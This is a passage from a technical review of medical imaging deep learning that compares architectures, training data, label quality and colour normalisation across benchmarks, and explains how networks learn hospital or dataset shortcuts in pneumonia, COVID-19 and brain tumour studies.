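Nearly all the scores so far come from internal tests. Even when a collection contains scans from several hospitals, as BraTS does, random folds put scans from the same hospitals into both the training and the test data. These results show that new architectures seldom beat a well-configured older one on familiar data, but the choice may still matter elsewhere. Two networks can score the same internally while relying on different image features, some of which may be missing at the next site. The two elbow X-ray models had similar internal scores but very different external ones. Doerrich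 and colleagues did not test on shifted data, but they cite earlier research in which transformers performed better on it than convolutional networks.

*U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the largest benchmark to test both situations, gave similar results. It trained 100 variants of the U-Net on 20 datasets and tested them, without further training, on eight datasets from other sources. Performance was measured by IoU, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover (an IoU of 80 per cent corresponds to a Dice score of 89). On the internal tests, more than 80 per cent of the variants had no statistically significant advantage over the plain U-Net, and the best variant of each year improved by only 1 to 2 per cent on average over a decade. On the unseen datasets, the improvement was more than 3 per cent, and many more of the gains were statistically significant. The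 plain U-Net ranked 25th on the internal tests and 72nd on the unseen datasets.

That drop is the strongest evidence here that architecture can matter even when models tie on internal data. However, Tang and colleagues used each variant's official settings, and its pretrained weights where these existed, so the training configuration varied along with the architecture. Swin-UMamba, for example, which starts from weights pretrained on everyday photographs, ranked fifth internally and third on the unseen data. Some of the variants' advantage at new sites may therefore come from pretraining.

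Tang and colleagues suggest instead that networks with a longer reach generalise better. The strong results of networks that mix convolution with attention fit this explanation, but the Mamba family also has a long reach and its average scores were weak. Separating the two explanations would require training the same variants with and without pretraining and testing them again on unseen data. The benchmark also used the same training data for every variant, so it does not show whether a U-Net trained on more varied scans would have matched the better variants.

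## What do experiments that vary both architecture and data find?

To compare the effects of data and architecture, researchers need to train several architectures on several datasets and test every combination on the same outside patients. Few have done this, and the closest example is a small study of glaucoma, an eye disease, with five networks and three datasets. A much larger benchmark of abdominal CT scans changed the training labels for only one of its 19 networks. Two studies of brain tumours trained all their networks on the same images and still found large differences between them on outside images, which seems to contradict the view that data matter most.

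### Nineteen architectures on scans from Baltimore and Basel

Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Touchstone Benchmark*, asked the inventors of 19 architectures to train their own networks on the same 5,195 CT scans from 76 hospitals in eight countries. The networks had to outline nine abdominal structures: the liver, spleen, stomach, pancreas, gallbladder, both kidneys, the aorta (the body's main artery) and the large vein beside it. The organisers then tested the networks on 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which had supplied no training scans, and 743 from University Hospital Basel. The inventors had no access to the Johns Hopkins scans and did not know that the organisers would use the Basel ones.

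Inventors have a strong incentive to configure their own networks well, so this design avoids the complaint that researchers configure rival networks carelessly. However, the training configuration varies along with the architecture. The table gives the average Dice score (%) over the nine structures for ten of the networks. MONAI is an open-source toolkit for medical imaging. The "CLIP" networks receive a numerical description of each organ's name from CLIP, a model that links images to text.

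| Network | Framework | Johns Hopkins | Basel |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | nnU-Net | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| STU-Net-L | nnU-Net | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| MedNeXt | nnU-Net | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| NexToU | nnU-Net | 87.8 | 72.9 |
| U-Net with CLIP | Vision-language | 87.1 | 77.3 |
| SwinUNETR with CLIP | Vision-language | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| SwinUNETR | MONAI | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| UNETR | MONAI | 83.3 | 46.8 |
| MedFormer | None | 89.0 | 80.0 |
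| SAM-Adapter | None | 73.4 | 28.8 |

At Johns Hopkins, the eight networks trained in the nnU-Net framework scored between 87.8 and 89.2, a spread of 1.4 points. Size made almost no difference. The plain U-Net, with 31 million parameters, scored 88.9, and the largest STU-Net, with 1,457 million, scored 89.0. The spread across all 19 networks was 15.8 points, but about half of that came from SAM-Adapter, which processes each slice of a scan separately.

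On the Basel scans, scores ranged from 28.8 to 83.0 across all networks, and from 72.9 to 83.0 within the nnU-Net family (78.7 to 83.0 excluding NexToU). UNETR scored 36.5 points lower on the Basel scans than on those from Johns Hopkins, whereas STU-Net-L scored only 6 points lower. Two networks with fairly similar scores at one outside hospital can therefore score very differently on another set of scans.

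The Basel test scans, however, come from a public collection of 1,228 scans, 485 of which were already in the training data through another public dataset. Bassi and colleagues argue that the remaining 743 are still a hard test because they show different parts of the body. Nearly all the 485 training scans contain all nine structures, but the liver is missing from 40 per cent of the test scans and the gallbladder from 82 per cent. The wide spread in results at Basel probably reflects these unusual views more than a change of hospital. If so, some networks performed much better than others on views that the training data covered poorly.

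Bassi and colleagues warn against reading their table as a ranking of architectures. Most of the top networks are convolutional and were trained in the nnU-Net framework, so the organisers cannot tell whether convolution or the framework explains the networks' performance. SwinUNETR and UNETR were also trained on smaller blocks, 96 voxels a side, which hold less than half as many voxels as the blocks used to train the nnU-Net U-Net.

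SwinUNETR appears twice in the table, scoring 55.8 at Basel in MONAI and 74.5 in the vision-language framework, a difference of 18.7 points. Within the vision-language framework, a U-Net scored only 2.8 points more than SwinUNETR. The two versions differ somewhat in size (73 and 62 million parameters) and one has extra input from CLIP, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Isensee and colleagues also found that SwinUNETR's score could depend heavily on the framework. MedFormer, which mixes convolution with attention, did about as well as the nnU-Net family at Johns Hopkins with settings that its inventors partly chose by trial and error, so a good configuration evidently doesn't have to come from nnU-Net.

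Scores also varied between groups of patients. At Johns Hopkins, every network's scores declined with age from around fifty, and on average the networks did worse on patients with cancer. The average network did worse on women than on men and worse on African American patients than on white patients, but several of the best networks showed no statistically significant difference between these groups. A better network may therefore reduce some of these differences, though apparently not the effect of age.

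### Correcting the labels for one network

In one experiment, Bassi and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the training data. Their training collection combines 16 public datasets whose annotators followed different conventions. In one dataset, for instance, the outlines of the aorta omit part of its upper end. An automatic check that compared each outline with the organ's expected shape flagged 32.4 per cent of the aorta labels and 2.6 per cent of the kidney labels as faulty. Radiologists and AI tools revised the labels, reducing these figures to 5.4 and 0.6 per cent. The researchers then retrained ResEncL, a U-Net with residual connections, on the revised collection.

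| Structure | Johns Hopkins, original labels | Johns Hopkins, corrected | Basel, original labels | Basel, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 81.4 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 84.2 |
| Right kidney | 92.6 | 92.7 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| Left kidney | 91.9 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Stomach | 93.4 | 93.5 | 78.9 | 80.9 |
| Average of all nine | 88.8 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 84.5 |

Correcting the labels raised ResEncL's aorta score by 6.6 points at Johns Hopkins and 10.4 at Basel. With the original labels, the aorta scores of the eight nnU-Net networks differ by up to 5.4 points at Johns Hopkins and 14.2 at Basel, or by up to 2.1 and 6.5 if NexToU is excluded. For this one structure, correcting the labels improved ResEncL more than switching to any of the other seven networks would have.

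The nine-organ average rose by only 0.7 and 1.8 points because the aorta makes up a ninth of it. A team that looked only at averages could easily have concluded that label quality hardly matters. The stomach score at Basel rose by 2.0 points although the corrections were aimed at the aorta and kidneys, so retraining alone may move a score by about that much. Retraining could therefore explain the kidney gains of 1.0 and 1.3 points, but the gain on the aorta is far too large to be explained this way.

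Bassi and colleagues conclude that networks can tolerate a moderate share of faulty labels (2.6 per cent) but not a large one (32.4 per cent). This conclusion rests on only two organs, and the kind of error may matter as much as the number. Most of the aorta errors were incomplete outlines, and a network can learn a repeated omission as though it were part of the task. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out.

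A different architecture could also make up for the faulty aorta labels, but only at one site. Without corrected labels, NexToU scored 86.4 on the aorta at Johns Hopkins, close to the 88.0 that ResEncL reached with them. At Basel, NexToU scored 61.5, well below ResEncL's 73.8 with the same uncorrected labels. NexToU learns rules about how organs touch and enclose one another, which might help it complete a shortened aorta. This explanation is doubtful, though, because UCTransNet had much the same pattern without such rules, scoring 86.5 at Johns Hopkins and 49.7 at Basel. Testing only at Johns Hopkins would have made changing the architecture look nearly as good as correcting the labels.

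### Five networks and three sources of eye photographs

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the pale hollow at the disc's centre. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, used three public datasets of these photographs: ACRIMA (705 images), ORIGA (650) and RIM-ONE DL (485). They trained five convolutional networks on each dataset with identical settings and three random seeds, which made 45 trained networks. All started from weights pretrained on everyday photographs. They tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on all the images in the other two. The table gives the AUC, averaged over networks and seeds.

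| Training data | Tested on ACRIMA | Tested on ORIGA | Tested on RIM-ONE DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

The average internal AUC was 0.913 and the average external AUC was 0.702, a generalisation gap of 0.211. AUC fell by at least 0.179 for every architecture. The gap may be somewhat overestimated because the datasets do not identify patients, so photographs of a patient's two eyes could have ended up on both sides of an internal split. This might help explain the nearly perfect score within ACRIMA. Leaving out the networks trained on ACRIMA reduces the gap to 0.157.

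Each column of the table keeps the test images fixed while the training data change. Counting only external results, AUC differed between the two outside training datasets by 0.107 on ACRIMA, 0.014 on ORIGA and 0.098 on RIM-ONE DL. The average external AUC of the five architectures ranged from 0.680 for MobileNetV2 to 0.739 for EfficientNet-B0, a difference of 0.059. On two of the three test sets, the choice of training data therefore mattered more than architecture did on average, even though the comparison included five architectures and only two outside datasets.

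Averages over all the test sets can hide larger differences between architectures. MobileNetV2 trained on RIM-ONE DL scored 0.506 on ACRIMA, which is chance level. All five networks averaged 0.635 there, so the other four must have averaged 0.667, and the gap between the best and worst networks was at least 0.16. That is larger than the 0.107 difference between the two training sets on the same test. MobileNetV2's score is also the lowest among 30 combinations of network, training set and outside test set, so bad luck probably explains some of the gap. Still, a team with only the RIM-ONE DL images to train on could have lost more performance through a poor choice of network than through lacking the other training set.

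Rahman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two architectures. Because they compared ten pairs of networks, they required a p-value below 0.005, and the smallest they found was 0.021. With only three seeds, the average difference between two networks must be about eight times the standard deviation of the three paired differences to reach that threshold. If that standard deviation were 0.02, the average difference would have to exceed 0.16. The study could therefore easily have missed a useful advantage for EfficientNet-B0. It also does not cover transformers, since all five networks are convolutional.

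The datasets differed in more than their patients and cameras. The researchers cropped the ORIGA images themselves, more loosely than the images in the other two collections. Glaucoma made up 26 per cent of ORIGA and 56 per cent of ACRIMA, and the labelling rules may have differed. Any of these differences could explain why networks trained on ORIGA did best on outside images.

### Pooling, colour and thresholds

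Rahman and colleagues also trained the five networks on two datasets together and tested them on the third. The average AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one dataset. Pooling gave an AUC 0.034 higher than training on the worse of the two datasets alone, but 0.048 lower than training on the better one. A team usually does not know in advance which dataset is better, so pooling gives some protection against a bad choice.

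More images did not help here. When the researchers cut the combined dataset to the size of a single one, the AUC was 0.712, slightly higher than with all the images but within the variation between seeds. The smaller pool raised the AUC by 0.043 on ACRIMA and lowered it by 0.043 on RIM-ONE DL. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the full pool's effect runs from a loss of 0.036 to a gain of 0.023, which rules out a large average benefit in these three datasets but not a small one. The pool combined only two sources, which may have differed from each other as much as from the third.

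Changing the colours of the images worked better. ACRIMA photographs are a strong orange-red, RIM-ONE DL ones are darker, and ORIGA ones are more yellow-brown. The researchers separated each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and adjusted every pixel value x in a channel to

x′ = m₀ + s₀(x − m)/s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that channel in the image, and m₀ and s₀ are the averages of these quantities over the training images. An image from a new camera then has roughly the same overall colour as the training images. The external AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.755, a gain of 0.053 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.060, while the internal AUC hardly changed. This colour adjustment is part of the training configuration, and on average it helped almost as much as moving from the worst architecture to the best. ResNet-50 rose from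 0.683 to 0.763, above EfficientNet-B0's 0.739 without the adjustment.

The colour adjustment also narrowed the gap between training sets. On ACRIMA, it raised the AUC from 0.635 to 0.795 for networks trained on RIM-ONE DL and from 0.742 to 0.801 for those trained on ORIGA, reducing ORIGA's advantage from 0.107 to 0.006. Most of that advantage apparently came from a difference in colour that a few lines of code could remove. The adjustment helped much less on the other test sets, where the average AUC rose by 0.016 (ORIGA) and 0.033 (RIM-ONE DL).

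Random changes of brightness, contrast and colour during training raised the average external AUC to 0.754, practically the same. Two other ways of evening out lighting and contrast reached 0.733 and 0.712, and simply balancing the red, green and blue channels gave 0.696, no better than using no method at all. Rahman and colleagues chose the methods before they started but could identify the best one only from the results, so its lead may be partly due to chance. Even with the best method, a gap of 0.155 remained.

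The networks' thresholds also transferred badly. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity on images from the training source. On images from other sources, average specificity dropped from 0.870 to 0.506, so the networks flagged about half of the healthy eyes. Networks trained on ACRIMA and tested on RIM-ONE DL flagged more than 80 per cent of healthy eyes. Part of this may be an artefact, because many ACRIMA networks separated their validation images perfectly, so a wide range of thresholds would have scored equally well.

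Choosing a new threshold using a labelled tenth of the new images (48 to 70 photographs) raised specificity to 0.670 but lowered sensitivity from 0.726 to 0.609. The average of the two rose by only 0.023. Changing the threshold can trade false alarms for missed cases without improving how well the network ranks patients. If 3.5 per cent of the people screened had glaucoma, only about 6 per cent of those flagged at the new threshold would have it.

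On a fourth dataset, G1020, the average AUC stayed between 0.492 and 0.502 with every colour treatment, and pooling made no difference. Networks trained on part of G1020 reached only 0.523 on the rest. The cup-to-disc ratio, which normally helps doctors to recognise glaucoma, gave an AUC of 0.526 when the researchers calculated it from the dataset's own outlines. They could not tell whether the labels depend on information that the optic disc does not show or whether their own cropping and preprocessing removed the relevant information. In either case, a team that tested only on G1020 would have found no difference between good and bad networks or training sets.

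### Two brain tumour studies in which the networks diverged

Two studies from November 2026 suggest the opposite. In both, networks with similar scores on internal data performed very differently on outside images. The networks sorted MRI images into four classes: glioma (a tumour of the brain tissue), meningioma (a tumour of the surrounding membranes), pituitary tumour and no tumour.

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks on 4,523 images from a popular public collection. The external images came from BDNeuro-MRI, a dataset that its publishers say came from a hospital in Bangladesh. The table gives each network's accuracy, the percentage of images it classified correctly. The "clean" column covers the 773 internal test images with no near-duplicate in the collection's training folder and no patient known to appear there.

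| Network | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) | Internal | Internal, clean | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | Labelled photographs | 303 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny (convolutional) | Photographs | 28 | 95.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M (convolutional) | Labelled photographs | 53 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| DINOv2-L (transformer) | Unlabelled images | 304 | 94.8 | 90.8 | 92.7 |
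| Swin-V2-S (transformer) | Labelled photographs | 49 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| MedSigLIP-448 (transformer) | Medical images with text | 429 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 77.6 |

The networks were about one point apart on internal data but 17 points apart on external data. No pair differed significantly on the internal data after correction for multiple comparisons, whereas 12 of the 15 pairs did on the external data. MedSigLIP had the highest accuracy on the validation images but did worst on the external images, so a team without external data would probably have chosen it.

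In the internal test, the source of an image affected accuracy more than the choice of network did. The public collection combines several older ones. Each of the six networks correctly classified at least 98.4 per cent of the images from one older collection, but only 80.2 to 85.5 per cent of those from another, where the curator had doubts about the labels. In the external test, by contrast, the choice of network mattered a great deal.

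Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, combined four public datasets and compared six networks. For the internal test, they divided the images into five folds, keeping visually similar images in the same fold. For the external test, they trained on three of the datasets and tested on the fourth.

| Network | Pretrained | Parameters (millions) | Internal accuracy | External accuracy |
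|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 5.3 | 98.2 | 78.4 |
| Xception | Yes | 22.9 | 97.4 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 25.6 | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 1.2 | 98.4 | 66.2 |
| Simple convolutional network | No | 1.5 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| Convolutional network with attention | No | 2.8 | 80.7 | 56.5 |

ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 scored almost the same on the internal test but differed by 12 points on the external one. Every network scored 20 to 32 points lower on the external test than on the internal one. Not all of this loss is due to the change of source, because the dataset left out of training was by far the largest, with 35,500 of the 49,196 images before duplicates were removed. The networks in the external test therefore trained on less than half as many images as those in the internal test, with a different balance of classes.

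### Do duplicates, model size or pretraining explain the divergence?

Duplicates don't seem to explain the findings. Asare found that 72 per cent of BDNeuro-MRI consisted of near-copies of images in the public collection, removed them, and tested on the remaining 1,675 images. A stricter filter, which left 1,485 images, lowered accuracy by less than one point and did not change the conclusions. Gupta and Gupta removed 550 exact duplicates and 8,024 near-duplicates before splitting their data. Without such filtering, the external tests would have included many images almost identical to the training data, and the networks' results would probably have been more similar.

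Asare suggests that duplicates are one reason the internal test did not separate the networks. The clean subset only weakly supports this. Every network was about four points less accurate on it, but the networks were still just 1.4 points apart. They separated only on images from another source, and it is unclear how new that source was, given the number of copies in it. Four of the six networks did better on the external images than on the clean internal ones, so the external set may have been easier for them.

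Model size explains little in Asare's results, where the largest network came last and the smallest came second. Gupta and Gupta also conclude that size was not the deciding factor in their study. Their three largest networks did best on the outside dataset, but these were also the only three that were pretrained. Among both the pretrained networks and the others, the smallest had the highest accuracy on that dataset.

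Pretraining is a much more plausible explanation. Every pretrained network in their study beat every network that started from random weights on the outside dataset. ResNet-50, which was pretrained, scored 3 points below ShuffleNetV2, which was not, on internal data but 5.5 points above it on external data. No architecture was tested both with and without pretraining, so the results cannot show how much of EfficientNet-B0's 12-point lead over ShuffleNetV2 comes from its design. The two networks also used different loss functions, and the researchers report training only the added final layers of EfficientNet-B0 but all of ShuffleNetV2. EfficientNet-B0 also had the highest average external AUC in the glaucoma study, where every network was pretrained, which weakly suggests that its design helps.

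All six of Asare's networks were pretrained, but on different data. ViT-L/16 did best on the external images and MedSigLIP did worst. Both are large transformers that compare all patches of an image with one another, so architecture family can hardly explain the 17-point difference between them. The most closely matched pair in the table, ViT-L/16 and DINOv2-L, have almost the same size and structure, differ mainly in pretraining, and scored 2.3 points apart.

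MedSigLIP also had different training settings, with images of 448 pixels a side instead of 224 and batches of 8 instead of 32. When Asare gave ConvNeXt larger images, its accuracy on the internal test rose to 95.9 per cent, but adding MedSigLIP's batch size and pixel scaling lowered it to 94.2 per cent. Asare reports these variants only for the internal test, so it is unclear whether MedSigLIP failed on the external images because of its pretraining, its settings or something else.

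Chance in training is another possible explanation. Asare trained each network with one seed. The significance tests count the images that only one of two trained networks classifies correctly, so they show that these trained networks differ, but not that the same architectures would differ in the same way after another training run. The tuberculosis model of Akhtar and colleagues varied far more between seeds on outside images than on internal ones. If brain tumour networks do the same, some of the external differences could disappear or change direction with new seeds. Gupta and Gupta also give a single external result for each network.

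Averaging the six networks' predicted probabilities with equal weights gave an external accuracy of 95.0 per cent, as good as the best single network. When Asare instead chose the weights using the internal validation images, MedSigLIP received 71 per cent of the weight and external accuracy was 78.3 per cent. A team that cannot test externally could therefore guard against choosing a poor network by averaging several with equal weights, rather than weighting them by internal scores.

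MedSigLIP's failure also looks less severe when measured by AUC. Averaged over the four classes, its AUC was 0.985 internally and 0.981 externally, even though its accuracy fell by nearly 18 points. It still ranked the images well within each class, but its scores had shifted so that the wrong class often scored highest. About 320 of its 375 errors were tumours that it classified as "no tumour", the most dangerous kind of mistake in practice. Correcting the scores using some labelled images from the new source might fix much of this without changing the architecture or retraining, though Asare did not try it. The shift may have come from the composition of the training data. In the collection's training folder, 87 per cent of the healthy scans came from a single older dataset, while most of the tumours came from elsewhere.

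## Can the make-up of a dataset teach a model the wrong cue?

When healthy scans and tumour scans come mostly from different datasets, as in the collection Asare used, a network can lower its training error by learning to recognise which dataset a scan came from. This shortcut also works on internal test images, because they come from the same sources, so a developer may notice the problem only when the network is used at another hospital.

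### How a shortcut forms

Suppose that 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 1.2 per cent of those from hospital B. For each X-ray, the network outputs a probability p. The penalty is −ln p if the patient has pneumonia and −ln(1 − p) if not, and training lowers the average penalty step by step:

- At first the network cannot tell the X-rays apart, so its best output is the overall pneumonia rate. If A supplies 42,396 X-rays and B supplies 112,120, this rate is 10.3 per cent and the average penalty is 0.331.
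- X-rays from A and B also differ in contrast, in the position of the patient and in the markers that staff place in the picture. Training strengthens any response to these differences that lowers the penalty.
- Once the network recognises the hospital, it can output 34.2 per cent for every X-ray from A and 1.2 per cent for every X-ray from B. The average penalty drops to 0.224, about a third lower, although the network has learned nothing about lungs.
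- Signs of pneumonia lower the penalty further, so the network ends up combining them with the hospital.

If the signs of pneumonia are equally informative at both hospitals, the best possible prediction is

ln odds(pneumonia) = ln odds(pneumonia at that hospital) + ln L,

where L is how much more common the visible signs are in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. The odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at A and 0.012 at B, so the same shadow on a lung gets odds 43 times as high at A. This is sound reasoning as long as every patient comes from A or B. At a third hospital, the X-rays may resemble A's merely because the scanner is the same make, and the hospital term then misleads.

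Any architecture that can distinguish the hospitals can learn this shortcut. But if pneumonia were equally common at A and B, recognising the hospital would not lower the penalty.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three institutions

The figures for A and B come from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396 (34.2 per cent with pneumonia), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120 (1.2 per cent) and Indiana University's network supplied 3,807 (1.0 per cent). The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for external testing. The table gives the AUC on each set of test images.

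| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined internal test and 0.815 at Indiana. But ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. About 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without pneumonia came from NIH. Because this ranking has only two levels, its AUC is the average of these two shares, or roughly 0.86.

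The joint model was hardly better at detecting signs of pneumonia in the lungs than the two single-hospital models. When it was tested within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital is useless, its AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733, almost the same as those of the models trained on that hospital alone. Its AUC at Indiana was no lower than these, and was higher than that of either single-hospital model there. The generalisation gap of 0.116 therefore seems to come mostly from an inflated internal score. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the joint model's AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

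Such an inflated score can still mislead a hospital. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the joint model flagged 29 per cent of patients without pneumonia in the combined internal test and 77 per cent at Indiana.

### Changing only where the pneumonia cases come from

The natural comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the shortcut, because the institutions differed in many other ways. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 14 years older than Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

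Zech and colleagues therefore built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Exactly 5 per cent of each cohort had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied. The "hospital alone" column in the table gives the AUC, calculated from these shares, for ranking patients only by hospital.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
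|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores were practically the same. With unequal rates, the internal AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.16, while the AUC at Indiana was lower. This is much stronger evidence than the natural comparison because the architecture, training configuration, hospitals, labelling rules, number of patients and overall pneumonia rate stayed the same. A difference in age or labelling between the hospitals could not by itself explain a gap that appears only when the rates are unequal.

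The evidence that imbalance lowered scores at Indiana is weaker than the evidence that it inflated internal scores. The confidence intervals at Indiana overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort, 0.552 to 0.730 for the last one), and the researchers tested each model's internal score against its external score rather than comparing the Indiana scores with one another. In the most extreme cohorts, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases came from one hospital, so the network was trained on less varied examples of the disease, which could account for some of the lower scores at Indiana.

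### How easily can a network recognise the source?

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH X-rays, 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai ones and 95.6 per cent of Indiana ones. The metal token that staff use to mark the patient's left or right side was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

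Data from a single hospital can still teach a model the wrong cue. A network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set as coming from inpatients or emergency patients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 against 32.8 per cent).

Cropping and standardising chest X-rays does surprisingly little to hide which dataset they came from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four large public datasets, three American and one Spanish. They converted all the images to the same size and compression, then trained three networks to identify the dataset each image came from. They repeated this with images cropped to the lungs, images with everything except the heart and lung region blacked out, and images showing only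 the outlines of the organs. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one percentage. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Network | Cropped to the lungs | Heart and lung region only | Organ outlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (convolutional, 2012) | 97.8 | 95.5 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 99.3 | 99.0 | 88.6 |
| ViT (transformer) | 95.4 | 91.6 | 61.3 |

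ResNet-50 still scored 62.5 after the researchers scrambled all the pixels of the cropped images, which left only the mixture of grey values. When they randomly changed brightness, blur and texture and blended pairs of images during training, its score on the unscrambled crops fell only to 96.0. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that another convolutional network recognised the same four datasets almost perfectly.

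The transformer was worse at this task, which might suggest that it would be less prone to shortcuts. Dack and Dai mention that transformers rely less on fine texture but are also harder to train, and a transformer that scores 91.6 on the heart and lung region could still use most of the difference between sources. The patients in the four datasets also differ, so the networks may be partly recognising real anatomy or disease. Even if a diagnostic network can recognise the source, doing so helps it only if the source predicts the diagnosis.

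### COVID-19 models and a perfect link

In many early COVID-19 datasets, the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly because all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, which others had gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 older NIH X-rays. A DenseNet-121 trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A model trained on the Spanish data also did much worse when tested on the first dataset. The Spanish images all came from one region and were published by the same research team, but the positive and negative ones still belonged to separate collections from different periods.

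To find out what the network was using, the researchers edited the X-rays. They swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. This divided the network's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive patient and multiplied them by about a million for the negative patient. In 1,000 control swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive patient's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative patient's odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These edits are better evidence than heatmaps of the regions a network responds to, because they change the suspected cue and measure the result.

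DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether concept shift could explain the gap, since the COVID-19 images from publications may have shown unusually clear disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It was also no smaller with AlexNet or with a simple statistical model on top of a frozen network. This suggests that the dataset caused the problem rather than the complexity of the network, though the comparison did not include a transformer.

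An external test can miss a shortcut that exists at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in both datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 in the same way at both sites, a model can use it and still score well externally. So the half of the performance that remained in the external test may not all come from signs of disease.

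Better data collection appears to help. The 2023 paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the Spanish source of DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. Pairing those positives with another collection's negatives created a shortcut, but BIMCV's own positive and negative images may be comparable. The method can find only the cues that researchers think to test for.

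### Diagnosing pneumonia without looking at the picture

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when all its images come from one well-known collection. Vangala and colleagues took the children's chest X-rays from their comparison of nine networks and trained a classifier to detect pneumonia using only the properties of each file, such as its size, dimensions and compression settings. Within the training pool, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992. On the official test images, it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

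Someone must have stored or processed the healthy and ill children's training images differently, and the official test images evidently do not follow the same pattern. Some researchers merge the training and test sets and split the images again at random. The file differences then appear on both sides of the split, and a network may improve its "internal" score by detecting them. Vangala and colleagues cite two studies that split the merged data this way and reported accuracies of 93.7 and 98.8 per cent. Their own transformer had an accuracy of 85.8 per cent on the official test, though the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

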